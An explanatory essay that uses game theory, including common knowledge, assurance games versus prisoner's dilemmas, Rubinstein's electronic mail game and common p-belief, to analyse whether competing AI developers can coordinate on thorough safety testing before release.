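# Common Knowledge and Safety Coordination Among Competing AI Developers

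## What common knowledge is and why AI developers might need it

In game theory and philosophy, a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The idea matters most when people want to do something only if others do it too. Companies that build the most capable AI systems may be in that position over safety. Testing a new model thoroughly before release takes time, and a company that does so while its rivals do not may lose customers to them and fall behind in research. Each company might be willing to test fully, or to develop more slowly, if it expected the others to do the same. Whether it can expect that depends on what the companies know about one another.

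The heads of two such companies said something close to this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, shared a stage in a session called *The Day After AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work). Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, and Amodei answered, "I would prefer that." *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, an issue of Transformer's weekly AI newsletter, reports the exchange. In a different panel, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post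 that reproduces the question, also quotes him as adding that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open their model of AI competition with these remarks and take them to mean that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. That is a fair reading of Hassabis, but it takes more inference for Amodei, who was agreeing with a wish for a slower pace, not answering a question about everyone pausing. Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down" would be difficult. Transformer reports that remark alongside Hassabis's point that a pause would need international collaboration, so "they" may have meant rival countries rather than Hassabis's company. Either man could also have said these things on stage without meaning them.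 But suppose both meant what Fudenberg and Koh take them to mean. What would each have to know before he could act on it?

### A testing game

In a simple game that makes the question precise, two developers are each about to release a model. Each chooses between full testing (running every safety test the model's abilities call for) and rushing (releasing after a partial check). Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs are illustrative. Higher numbers are better for the developer, and each cell lists developer 1's payoff first.

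| | Developer 2 tests fully | Developer 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer 1 rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best when both test, because neither falls behind and the risk of a disaster that hurts them both is low. A developer that tests alone is delayed, loses the market and still faces the risk from its rival's model, so it gets 0.

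An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per developer, from which no developer gains by changing its choice alone. If both test, a developer that switched to rushing would see its payoff fall from 4 to 3, so joint testing is an equilibrium. If both rush, a developer that switched to testing would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0, so joint rushing is also an equilibrium. (In a third equilibrium, each developer chooses at random and tests two times in three, but any small shift in expectations moves them towards one of the other two.) Both developers prefer joint testing, but joint rushing is just as stable once they expect it of each other.

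A developer's best choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to its rival testing fully. Full testing yields 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. Rushing yields 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Testing does at least as well as rushing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which requires p to be at least 2/3. This minimum is called the belief cutoff. A developer that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from testing and 2.6 from rushing, so it rushes, even though it would much prefer that both test.

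The cutoff depends on how the 2 points a developer loses by testing when its rival rushes compare with the 1 point it gains by testing when its rival tests. If customers paid extra for a well-tested model, so that a lone tester got 1 instead of 0, the cutoff would fall to 1/2. If rushing while the rival tested brought 3.5, the cutoff would rise to 4/5. If it brought more than 4, a developer would do better by rushing whatever it believed about its rival, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis's answer does not quite fit that description, because in a prisoner's dilemma a developer would want to carry on even if it were certain that everyone else would pause.

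So developer 1 needs to be at least two-thirds confident that developer 2 will test, and developer 2 needs the same confidence in developer 1 before it will test. To predict whether developer 2 will test, developer 1 therefore has to estimate what developer 2 expects developer 1 to do, which depends on what developer 2 thinks developer 1 expects, and so on. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same regress in 1960 with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each must guess where the other will look, knowing that the other is guessing too.

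Both developers could know the payoffs perfectly, know that each is rational, and know that the other knows all this, and still rush, because rushing is the rational response to a rival they expect to rush. They lack a shared expectation about which of the two equilibria they will play.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the term with a class whose students have each heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who has heard. If one student then says it aloud, everybody knows that everybody knows, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

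In symbols, let E be the set of possible situations, or states, in which the fact holds, and let K₁(E) be the set of states in which developer 1 knows it. Mutual knowledge is the overlap of K₁(E) and K₂(E). Write M(E) for it:

M(E) = K₁(E) ∩ K₂(E)

Then M(M(E)) is the set of states in which both developers know that they both know, and common knowledge is everything that survives the whole series:

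C(E) = M(E) ∩ M(M(E)) ∩ M(M(M(E))) ∩ …

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969), which aimed to explain how people keep to shared practices, such as language, without ever having agreed on them. (Morris Friedell had treated the mathematics in a technical report two years before.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis answered the objection that nobody can think infinitely many thoughts about what other people think by requiring reasons to believe rather than actual beliefs, and he derived the endless series of reasons from a short list of conditions. Everyone must have reason to believe that some state of affairs, such as an announcement in a room, has occurred. That state of affairs must give everyone reason to believe that everyone else has noticed it, and it must indicate the fact in question. Finally,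 people must share enough background and standards of reasoning that each can count on the others to draw the same conclusion.

Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because people can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. This matters for AI developers because two companies could each be sure that the other will test, and sure that the other is sure, while one of them is planning to rush.

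The mathematician Robert Aumann independently defined common knowledge. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), he used the definition to prove that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. If two developers openly stand by different estimates of a model's danger, then on Aumann's assumptions either they started from different priors or their estimates are not really common knowledge between them.

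His definition starts with all the states of the world that might be the actual one. Each person has a partition, which sorts these states into groups so that two states are in the same group if the person's information does not distinguish them. A person knows a fact if it is true in every state of the group that contains the actual one.

Here is a case with two developers and four states. The fact in question is that developer 2 has a full set of tests ready for its next model. Without a full set, it would have to rush. If the tests are ready, developer 2 sends developer 1 a private message, which may get lost. If the message arrives, developer 1 sends a private reply, which may also get lost.

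| State | What happens | Tests ready? | States developer 1 cannot rule out | States developer 2 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Message and reply both arrive | Yes | a, b | a |
| b | Message arrives, reply goes astray | Yes | a, b | b, c |
| c | Message goes astray | Yes | c, d | b, c |
| d | No tests, so no message | No | c, d | d |

Suppose the actual state is a, in which both the message and the reply arrived. Both developers know that the tests are ready, and each knows that the other knows. This is still not common knowledge, because developer 1 does not know that developer 2 knows that developer 1 knows. Developer 1 cannot tell whether its reply arrived, so it cannot rule out b. In b, developer 2 has received no reply and cannot rule out c. In c, developer 1 has received no message and cannot rule out d, where there are no tests.

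Aumann's definition turns this walk into a test. Start from the actual state, add every state that either developer cannot rule out there, then every state that either could not rule out from those, and continue until nothing new turns up. The fact is common knowledge if, and only if, it holds in every state collected. In symbols the partitions are

P₁ = {a, b}, {c, d}  and  P₂ = {a}, {b, c}, {d}

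and the walk from a collects {a, b, c, d}. The fact holds only in {a, b, c}, so it fails the test. (Mathematicians call the partition into such collected sets the meet of P₁ and P₂.) A short proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* confirms that this test and the endless series of "knows that the other knows" always give the same verdict. The proof works much as the example does: if the walk reaches even one state where the fact is false, some finite chain of knowledge breaks.

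### Private messages and public signals

Suppose developer 2 also publishes a notice whenever its tests are ready, in a place that both companies watch and know that both watch. The private messages can still get lost. The notice lets developer 1 distinguish state d from the others, so its groups become {a, b}, {c} and {d}. The walk from a now reaches only b and c, and the tests are ready in all three states. The companies therefore have common knowledge that the tests are ready, even in state c, where developer 1 never got the private message.

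A public signal is information that all parties receive and know that the others receive. Geurts (2024) illustrates this with an example about email. Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow by emailing them separately or by sending one email to both. Both men learn her plans either way, but only the joint email lets each know that the other has learned them. Similarly, if a developer briefs three rivals separately about its plans, each rival may be convinced but not know whether the other two have heard the same thing.

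Public signals can matter even when they contain nothing new. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of an old puzzle, two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once. She concludes that she must be messy too, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. The cook told them something they both knew, but before he spoke neither could be sure that the other knew it. By the same logic, a joint statement by AI companies that a certain test matters could change their behaviour even if each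 of them already thought so privately.

Publication alone does not guarantee common knowledge. Under Lewis's conditions, each party must expect the others to notice the signal and draw the same conclusion from it. If one company reads a long public technical report closely and another skims it, the main finding may still not be common knowledge between them. A published promise makes it common knowledge that a company promised to test, but not that it will. The testing game also does not require full certainty, since its cutoff is 2/3. Game theorists have a weaker notion, common p-belief, which replaces knowing at each step with believing with probability at least p.

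### What a rival would have to know

The statement "Developer 2 will test fully" is less simple than it looks in the game, because it depends on four kinds of fact about developer 2: its test standards, capability thresholds, actual conduct and intentions.

Test standards define "full testing." One company might take it to mean a week of automated checks by its own staff, while another takes it to mean two months of outside specialists trying to misuse the model. If each follows its own standard, both can believe they are testing fully while the stricter one thinks its rival is rushing.

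A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Suppose two companies run identical tests, but one would halt at a score where the other would continue. Knowing a rival's standards would not reveal this difference. The company with the lower threshold would stop alone, which is the outcome worth 0 in the game.

A developer can publish its standards and thresholds, but rivals usually learn late, or only in part, what it actually does. In Fudenberg and Koh's base model, each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops developing, and stopping is irreversible. Past a certain level of risk, a firm is willing to stop first because it knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. This argument fails if the firms cannot see each other stop. Hassabis has since proposed a way to make some conduct visible.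 According to Semafor, he wants developers to share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch, with a possible coordinated slowdown if major risks are found.

Nobody can directly inspect a developer's intentions, meaning what it will do next, including what it would do if it caught its rival rushing. Fudenberg and Koh discuss intentions under the term "trust", which they distinguish from "transparency", or how quickly firms see each other's stops. Their base model assumes common knowledge that both firms are rational. When they drop that assumption, each firm has to allow for the chance that its rival is a type that never stops, however clearly it can see what the rival has done so far.

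In the testing game, a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to really test, and doubts about any of the four kinds of fact lower that probability. Suppose developer 1 is 90 per cent sure that developer 2 means the same thing by full testing, 90 per cent sure that developer 2's thresholds would trigger the tests at the same point, and 80 per cent sure that developer 2 intends to carry out its policy and will do so. If these doubts are independent, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent. This is just below 2/3, so developer 1 rushes even though it is fairly confident on each point. If developer 2 published its standards and removed the doubt about what it means by full testing, the probability would rise to 72 per cent and developer 1 would test. But developer 2 has to make the same calculation about developer 1, and the result depends partly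 on whether developer 2 knows that developer 1 has read the published standards.

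## When knowledge of rivals can lead to restraint

Being sure that a rival will test leads a developer to test only if testing is its best reply. In the testing game it is, because a developer gets 4 if both test and 3 if it rushes while its rival tests. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to test if the other tests and to rush if the other rushes. If the reward for rushing alone rose from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release would keep most of the customers, a developer would do better to rush even if it were sure that its rival would test.

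| | Developer 2 tests fully | Developer 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer 1 rushes** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Testing still yields an average of 4p, where p is the probability that the rival tests. Rushing now yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is 2 − p more than testing. Since p is never more than 1, rushing is always better by at least one point. A developer that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will test expects 2.4 from testing and 3.8 from rushing, and one that is certain expects 4 and 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in its only equilibrium both developers rush, however much they know about each other's plans.

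### What separates the two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, 2025) gives a formula for the boundary between the two games. Its players are two countries, but the arithmetic applies equally to companies. Each player chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Whoever builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is less than 1/2. If either or both accelerate, both players lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

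Accelerating past a restrained rival raises a player's chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1 − x, and that is worth (1/2 − x)(A − B). It also brings the cost c. So the border is:

(1/2 − x)(A − B) > c: prisoner's dilemma

(1/2 − x)(A − B) < c: assurance game

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, accelerating alone adds 2 points of expected prize. When c = 1, a player accelerates whatever it believes about its rival. When c = 3, accelerating past a restrained rival loses a net 1 point, while holding back against an accelerating rival loses 2. These margins match those in the original testing game, so the belief cutoff is again 2/3. In general, the cutoff for these payoffs is (1/2 − x)(A − B)/c, so c = 10 would lower it to 1/5.

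The c in this formula covers only the player's own losses. A company that could lose at most its own value in a disaster has a smaller c than society does, so it may face a prisoner's dilemma over a risk that society would want it to avoid.

The size of the prize, A − B, is debatable. According to a Lawfare article on the military competition between the United States and China, there will be no finish line and a temporary lead will bring only minimal rewards. If that is right, A − B is small and the assurance game is more likely. Someone who expects the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance would put A − B so high that only a very large c could outweigh it.

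The effect of a lead is less clear. A developer far ahead may come first even at a careful pace, so it gains little by speeding up, but the laggard's choice also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for coming first are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

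More rivals generally make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk of disaster if AGI arrives. Even in an assurance game, extra rivals make it harder for a developer to be confident that all the others will show restraint. Suppose a developer needs all its rivals to test and gives each of them, independently, a 90 per cent chance of doing so. With three rivals, it is 73 per cent confident that all will test, but with four its confidence falls to 66 per cent, just below the cutoff of 2/3.

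Repeated play can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version above, suppose that each round leads to another with probability d, and that each developer tests until it sees the other rush, then rushes in every later round. A developer that rushes first gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 4 in every round. Testing is therefore at least as good as rushing if d is at least 1/3 and the developers can see each other rush. But as Abraham and colleagues point out, AGI is a one-time event, and a developer that reaches it first by rushing is never punished. In their repeated version, joint restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if restraint yields a higher payoff than joint acceleration in the meantime.

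### Why knowing a rival's capabilities can raise the risk

Some knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

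A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means that skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors worked out the equilibrium under three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, they know only their own, or they know everyone's. The table gives the results for two teams, with two sets of values put into their formulas. (Safety levels stop at 1 where the formula would go higher.)

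| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Disaster risk if e = 1, µ = 2 | Disaster risk if e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ 2e | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | own capability ÷ (1 + e) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | gap between the teams ÷ e | 42% | 42% |

Suppose e = 1, µ = 2, and the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team realises that it is probably ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95, which leaves a 5 per cent risk. If both capabilities are public, both teams know the gap is only 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent.

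Openness lowers the risk when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40 per cent risk. If it can see that its rival is far behind, it takes full precautions. The average risk depends on how often each case occurs. When enmity and µ are both low, as in the last column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. With e = 1 and µ = 2, having five teams instead of two would raise the three risks to 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

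Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that does not know even its own capability has little reason to think that cutting corners will win the race. But companies can hardly remain ignorant when they can test their own models and one another's released products, so the relevant comparison for them is between private and public knowledge.

That comparison also depends on how the race turns a lead into victory. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and add a measure, m, of how decisive a lead is. The chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

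e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the teams' scores and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. In the example they plot, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little by cutting corners, and both become more careful.

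They expect m to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers can see how resources lead to success. A race to improve models by familiar methods fits that description better than a search for an unknown breakthrough.

Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that knowing a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts and the US Air Force's own estimates led American officials to believe they were far behind in long-range missiles. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. More accurate knowledge might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in 1957 and showed that it was slightly ahead, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model,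 so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right.

In both models, the teams learn how good their rivals are at building AI but never observe how careful they are. A developer could in principle reveal its safety test standards, thresholds, conduct and intentions without revealing how far ahead it is, but in practice the two are hard to separate. A report that a model came close to a threshold for dangerous hacking ability shows rivals both that its developer ran the tests and how strong the model is. News about safety conduct can also reduce trust. A developer that was 70 per cent confident in its rival would test, but it would rush if news that the rival had cut its test period short lowered that confidence to 50 per cent.

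### The dispute over which game it is

Whether better knowledge of safety conduct would help at all depends on which game developers are really playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, argues that they are in a stag hunt if they take the danger seriously enough. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that does what its makers want, D the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and q the probability of losing control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium if qD is greater than (1 − q)W, or

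q > W ÷ (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

The post replies to people who think that racing wins out regardless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argues that a side that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has a working AGI, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. That would follow if W were greater than D. The post argues that the threshold does not depend on the harm of losing the race, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

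This is correct, but fear of losing raises the belief cutoff. Let W be 1, D be 9 and q be 20 per cent, and assume that two racing sides have equal chances. If the harm from losing to a rival's working AI is 1, a side needs to be 44 per cent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If the harm is 4, it needs to be 67 per cent confident. Restraint may therefore be hard to reach, as Ash claims, even if Ash is wrong about the type of game.

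The post also says that most heads of the leading Western AI companies take the danger seriously enough for its argument to apply to them, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at 10 per cent or more. But 10 per cent is the threshold when D is nine times W, so a modest change in D or W would change the game. A commenter on the post suggests that a leader who expects advanced AI to save him from dying of old age might value winning far more than the model allows. Outsiders don't know what ratio the executives have in mind, and the executives may not know either.

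Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because a side that fell months behind might never catch up, and because one side could too easily break out of it. His first reason concerns how much the winner stands to gain. The second is partly a doubt about whether the other side will keep its word, and such doubt can also cause a race in an assurance game.

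The most developed case for racing is the "suicide region" model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Suppose that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, that a safe one is worth 20 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other, that deployment costs 8, and that each side loses 100 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8, or −12. If the rival deploys first, a developer still bears the disaster risk and gets −20, so it deploys even though it expects a loss.

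If the harm from a disaster doubles, the two figures become −32 and −40. Deploying is still 8 points better because the danger is the same whether or not the developer deploys. With the original level of harm, a developer would deploy for any prize between 10 and 35, despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

The cancellation works because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. He says so when he compares his model with RAND's, which he thinks describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. In the testing game, he looks only at the column in which developer 2 rushes, where rushing is the best reply in both versions.

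If instead the rival holds back with probability p, and both get 0 if nobody deploys, waiting is worth −20(1 − p). That is at least as good as the −12 from deploying if p is 40 per cent or more. If the disaster is twice as bad, the cutoff falls to 20 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters when the rival might hold back. Tan's model explains why companies that expect one another to race will go on racing, but it does not show that they would race if they expected restraint.

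Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can race at an expected loss, in their case when the market is above a critical size. This finding alone does not show whether the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because firms in an assurance game would also race at a loss if each expected the others to race. They think commitment devices are among the policies that could improve matters in some conditions. Firms would need these devices most in a prisoner's dilemma, where assurances are not enough.

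In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts asks in effect why the companies do not simply leave the bad equilibrium. She names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, and asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if they talked and decided they wanted one. The question is hard to answer if they are in an assurance game. If the payoff for rushing alone is 5, though, each would have a reason to agree to the pause and then carry on. Her question also assumes that the four could bring in everyone else they needed, including China's leader, and work out how to check compliance.

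Hassabis's answer about a pause suggests that he sees an assurance game, but similar evidence is not available for every company that would have to take part, and their positions may differ. A company that is short of money or has just taken the lead may value rushing alone more than its rivals do.

### Common knowledge of danger

People who worry about AI sometimes suggest that racing would stop if everyone understood the danger and knew that everyone else did too. Abraham and colleagues make a more careful claim, that incentives will probably favour acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks, and that countries would also need ways to verify each other's commitments.

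The second part is necessary because common knowledge of the payoffs, including the harm from a disaster, does not determine which equilibrium the developers will play. If the danger is great enough and is common knowledge, they know that they are in an assurance game. Greater danger also lowers the cutoff, which fell to 1/5 in the RAND model when the harm was set at 10. But joint rushing remains an equilibrium there because a player that holds back alone still suffers the full harm.

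Common knowledge of danger would be enough to produce restraint if each developer's rushing added a large danger of its own. Suppose that when both rush, the combined risk is so high that each gets −1 instead of 2. In the original game, a developer facing a rushing rival would then get 0 by testing and −1 by rushing, so it would test regardless of what it expected its rival to do. It would not even need to know what its rival thought about the danger.

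Disagreement about the danger causes a different problem. Suppose developer 1 values rushing alone at 3, as in the original game, while developer 2 thinks the danger is exaggerated and values it at 5.

| | Developer 2 tests fully | Developer 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer 1 rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developer 2 rushes no matter what developer 1 does. If developer 1 knows how developer 2 sees the danger, it expects this and rushes too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Joint rushing is the only equilibrium, although both would still prefer joint testing. Changing developer 2's estimate of the danger or making rushing less rewarding would help, but telling developer 2 more about developer 1's good conduct would not.

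Developers may also agree that AGI is dangerous but disagree about whose AGI would be safer. Tan calls the extra motive this creates a "saviour premium". In the numerical version of his model, a developer might think its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's only 60 per cent. Its expected loss if the rival deploys then rises from 20 to 40, and the confidence it needs before it will wait rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Both companies can hold this view of each other at once. Evidence about safety conduct could correct this view, whereas general agreement about the danger could not.

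Uncertainty about a rival's view can lead developers to rush, just as real disagreement can. Suppose both developers take the danger seriously, so that both are in the original assurance game, but each thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other does. Neither expects a developer that dismisses the danger to test. Even if developer 1 were certain that a worried rival would test, it could be at most 60 per cent confident that developer 2 would test. This is below the cutoff of 2/3, so developer 1 would rush, and developer 2 would rush for the same reason. Learning each other's views would remove that doubt, but to test, each would still have to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would act on its worry.

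## How much shared knowledge an equilibrium needs

Two worried developers who know that they are in an assurance game still have to expect each other to test. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) showed that two players need much less than common knowledge for this. Economists have often written as if common knowledge were required. Aumann himself once wrote that "the common knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory", a claim he and Brandenburger withdrew in the 1995 paper.

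In a simple case with two developers, their choices are an equilibrium if each is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the other will do, because each is then making its best reply to the other. Neither has to know that the other knows anything.

Developers can rarely be certain of each other's choices, so the main theorem is about conjectures, the probabilities that each player assigns to the other's choices. With two players, mutual knowledge is enough: if both know the payoffs, both know that both are rational, and both know the two conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, which is what "equilibrium" has meant so far.

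The testing game shows why. Suppose each developer gives the other a 70 per cent chance of testing, and each knows the other's estimate. Developer 2 can work out that a rational rival with 70 per cent confidence will test, since testing is worth 2.8 to it and rushing 2.7. So developer 2 should be certain that developer 1 will test. Only three pairs of conjectures pass this check, and they are the game's three equilibria: both developers are certain the other will test, both are certain the other will rush, or both put the chance of the other testing at exactly 2/3.

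With three or more players, the theorem also requires a common prior, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must be common knowledge too, although mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality is still enough. Without these conditions, two developers might disagree about what a third will do. Even if they agreed, their conjectures might not form an equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger show with an example. Rowena and Colin each pick heads or tails, while Matt either takes a sure 2 or bets that they will match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing if they don't. Everyone thinks Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to pick either side. If the two picked independently, as equilibrium requires, the bet would be worth 1.5 and Matt would take the sure 2. But Matt's information makes him think they have a three in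 four chance of matching, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. The players' conjectures do not form an equilibrium, even though all three players know them. Several AI developers could likewise agree on how likely each company is to test but disagree on how likely they are all to test at once.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. Aumann and Brandenburger acknowledge that knowing what someone else thinks is a demanding condition. Their example of someone who meets it is a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. She knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she knows.

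None of this helps two developers choose between joint testing and joint rushing. The theorem takes as given what the players expect and what they know about each other's expectations. If each developer is certain the other will rush, and both know this, they meet all of its conditions. They would need something to change both sides' expectations, and the obvious thing to try is sending messages.

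### The electronic mail game

Computer scientists had already found that messages can do surprisingly little to help people coordinate. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on separate hills can win only by attacking together, but the messengers between them may get caught. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned this problem into a game between players who each pursue their own interests. His argument also applies to the testing game.

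Suppose the danger from new models is either high or low. When it is high, the payoffs are those of the original testing game, where rushing alone yields 3. When it is low, rushing alone yields 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers initially think there is an 80 per cent chance that the danger is high, but only developer 1 finds out which it is. If the danger is high, developer 1's computer sends developer 2 a message. Developer 2's computer automatically confirms receipt, developer 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability e, here 10 per cent, of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

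When the danger is low, developer 1 rushes. Now take developer 2 when it has received nothing. Either the danger is low, which had a 20 per cent chance, or it is high and the first message got lost, which had an 8 per cent chance. Developer 2 therefore puts the chance of low danger at 20/28, or 71 per cent. Even if developer 1 always tested when the danger was high, developer 2 could be only 29 per cent confident that it was testing, so developer 2 rushes. (With these payoffs this step works for any e below 50 per cent.)

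Next, suppose developer 1 knows that the danger is high, has sent its message and has heard nothing back. Either the message got lost, with probability e, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that the message itself got lost is therefore

e ÷ (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 ÷ (2 − e)

The probability that the message got lost is more than one half however small e is, and it is 53 per cent when e is 10 per cent. If the message got lost, developer 2 has received nothing and will rush. Developer 1 can therefore be at most 47 per cent confident that developer 2 will test. This is below the belief cutoff of 2/3, so developer 1 rushes.

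Suppose the first message did arrive, and developer 2 has replied but heard nothing more. The same formula gives a 53 per cent chance that its reply got lost. In that case developer 1 is in the position just described and rushes, so developer 2 rushes too. The argument repeats at every later message. Whoever sent the last message thinks it probably got lost, which would leave the other developer at the previous step, where it rushes. Even after fifty confirmations, when both developers know that the danger is high, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, they still rush.

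*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) traces this result to two features of the game. The players cannot commit to a plan in advance, and if only one of them ends up acting, each would much rather it were the other. If developer 1 could commit to testing whenever the danger was high, and developer 2 to testing whenever it received the first message, both would test in 90 per cent of high-danger cases. Without commitment, the plan fails because developer 1 no longer wants to follow it after waiting for a reply and receiving none.

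### Believing instead of knowing

Perfect common knowledge is so hard to get that game theorists looked for an approximation with nearly the same effect. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. The electronic mail game shows that a long but finite chain of "knows that the other knows" is not a close enough approximation.

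One can check for common p-belief without going through the whole series. A fact is common p-belief whenever a situation holds in which everyone gives probability at least p to the fact and at least p to being in that very situation. Kajii and Morris (1997) explain and generalise this method in *Common p-Belief*.

Suppose developer 1 sends a single message when the danger is high, and developer 2's computer does not confirm it. If the message arrives, developer 2 is certain both that the danger is high and that the message arrived. Developer 1 knows that the danger is high and is 90 per cent sure that the message arrived. Whenever both facts are true, each developer is therefore at least 90 per cent sure of them, so high danger is common 0.9-belief.

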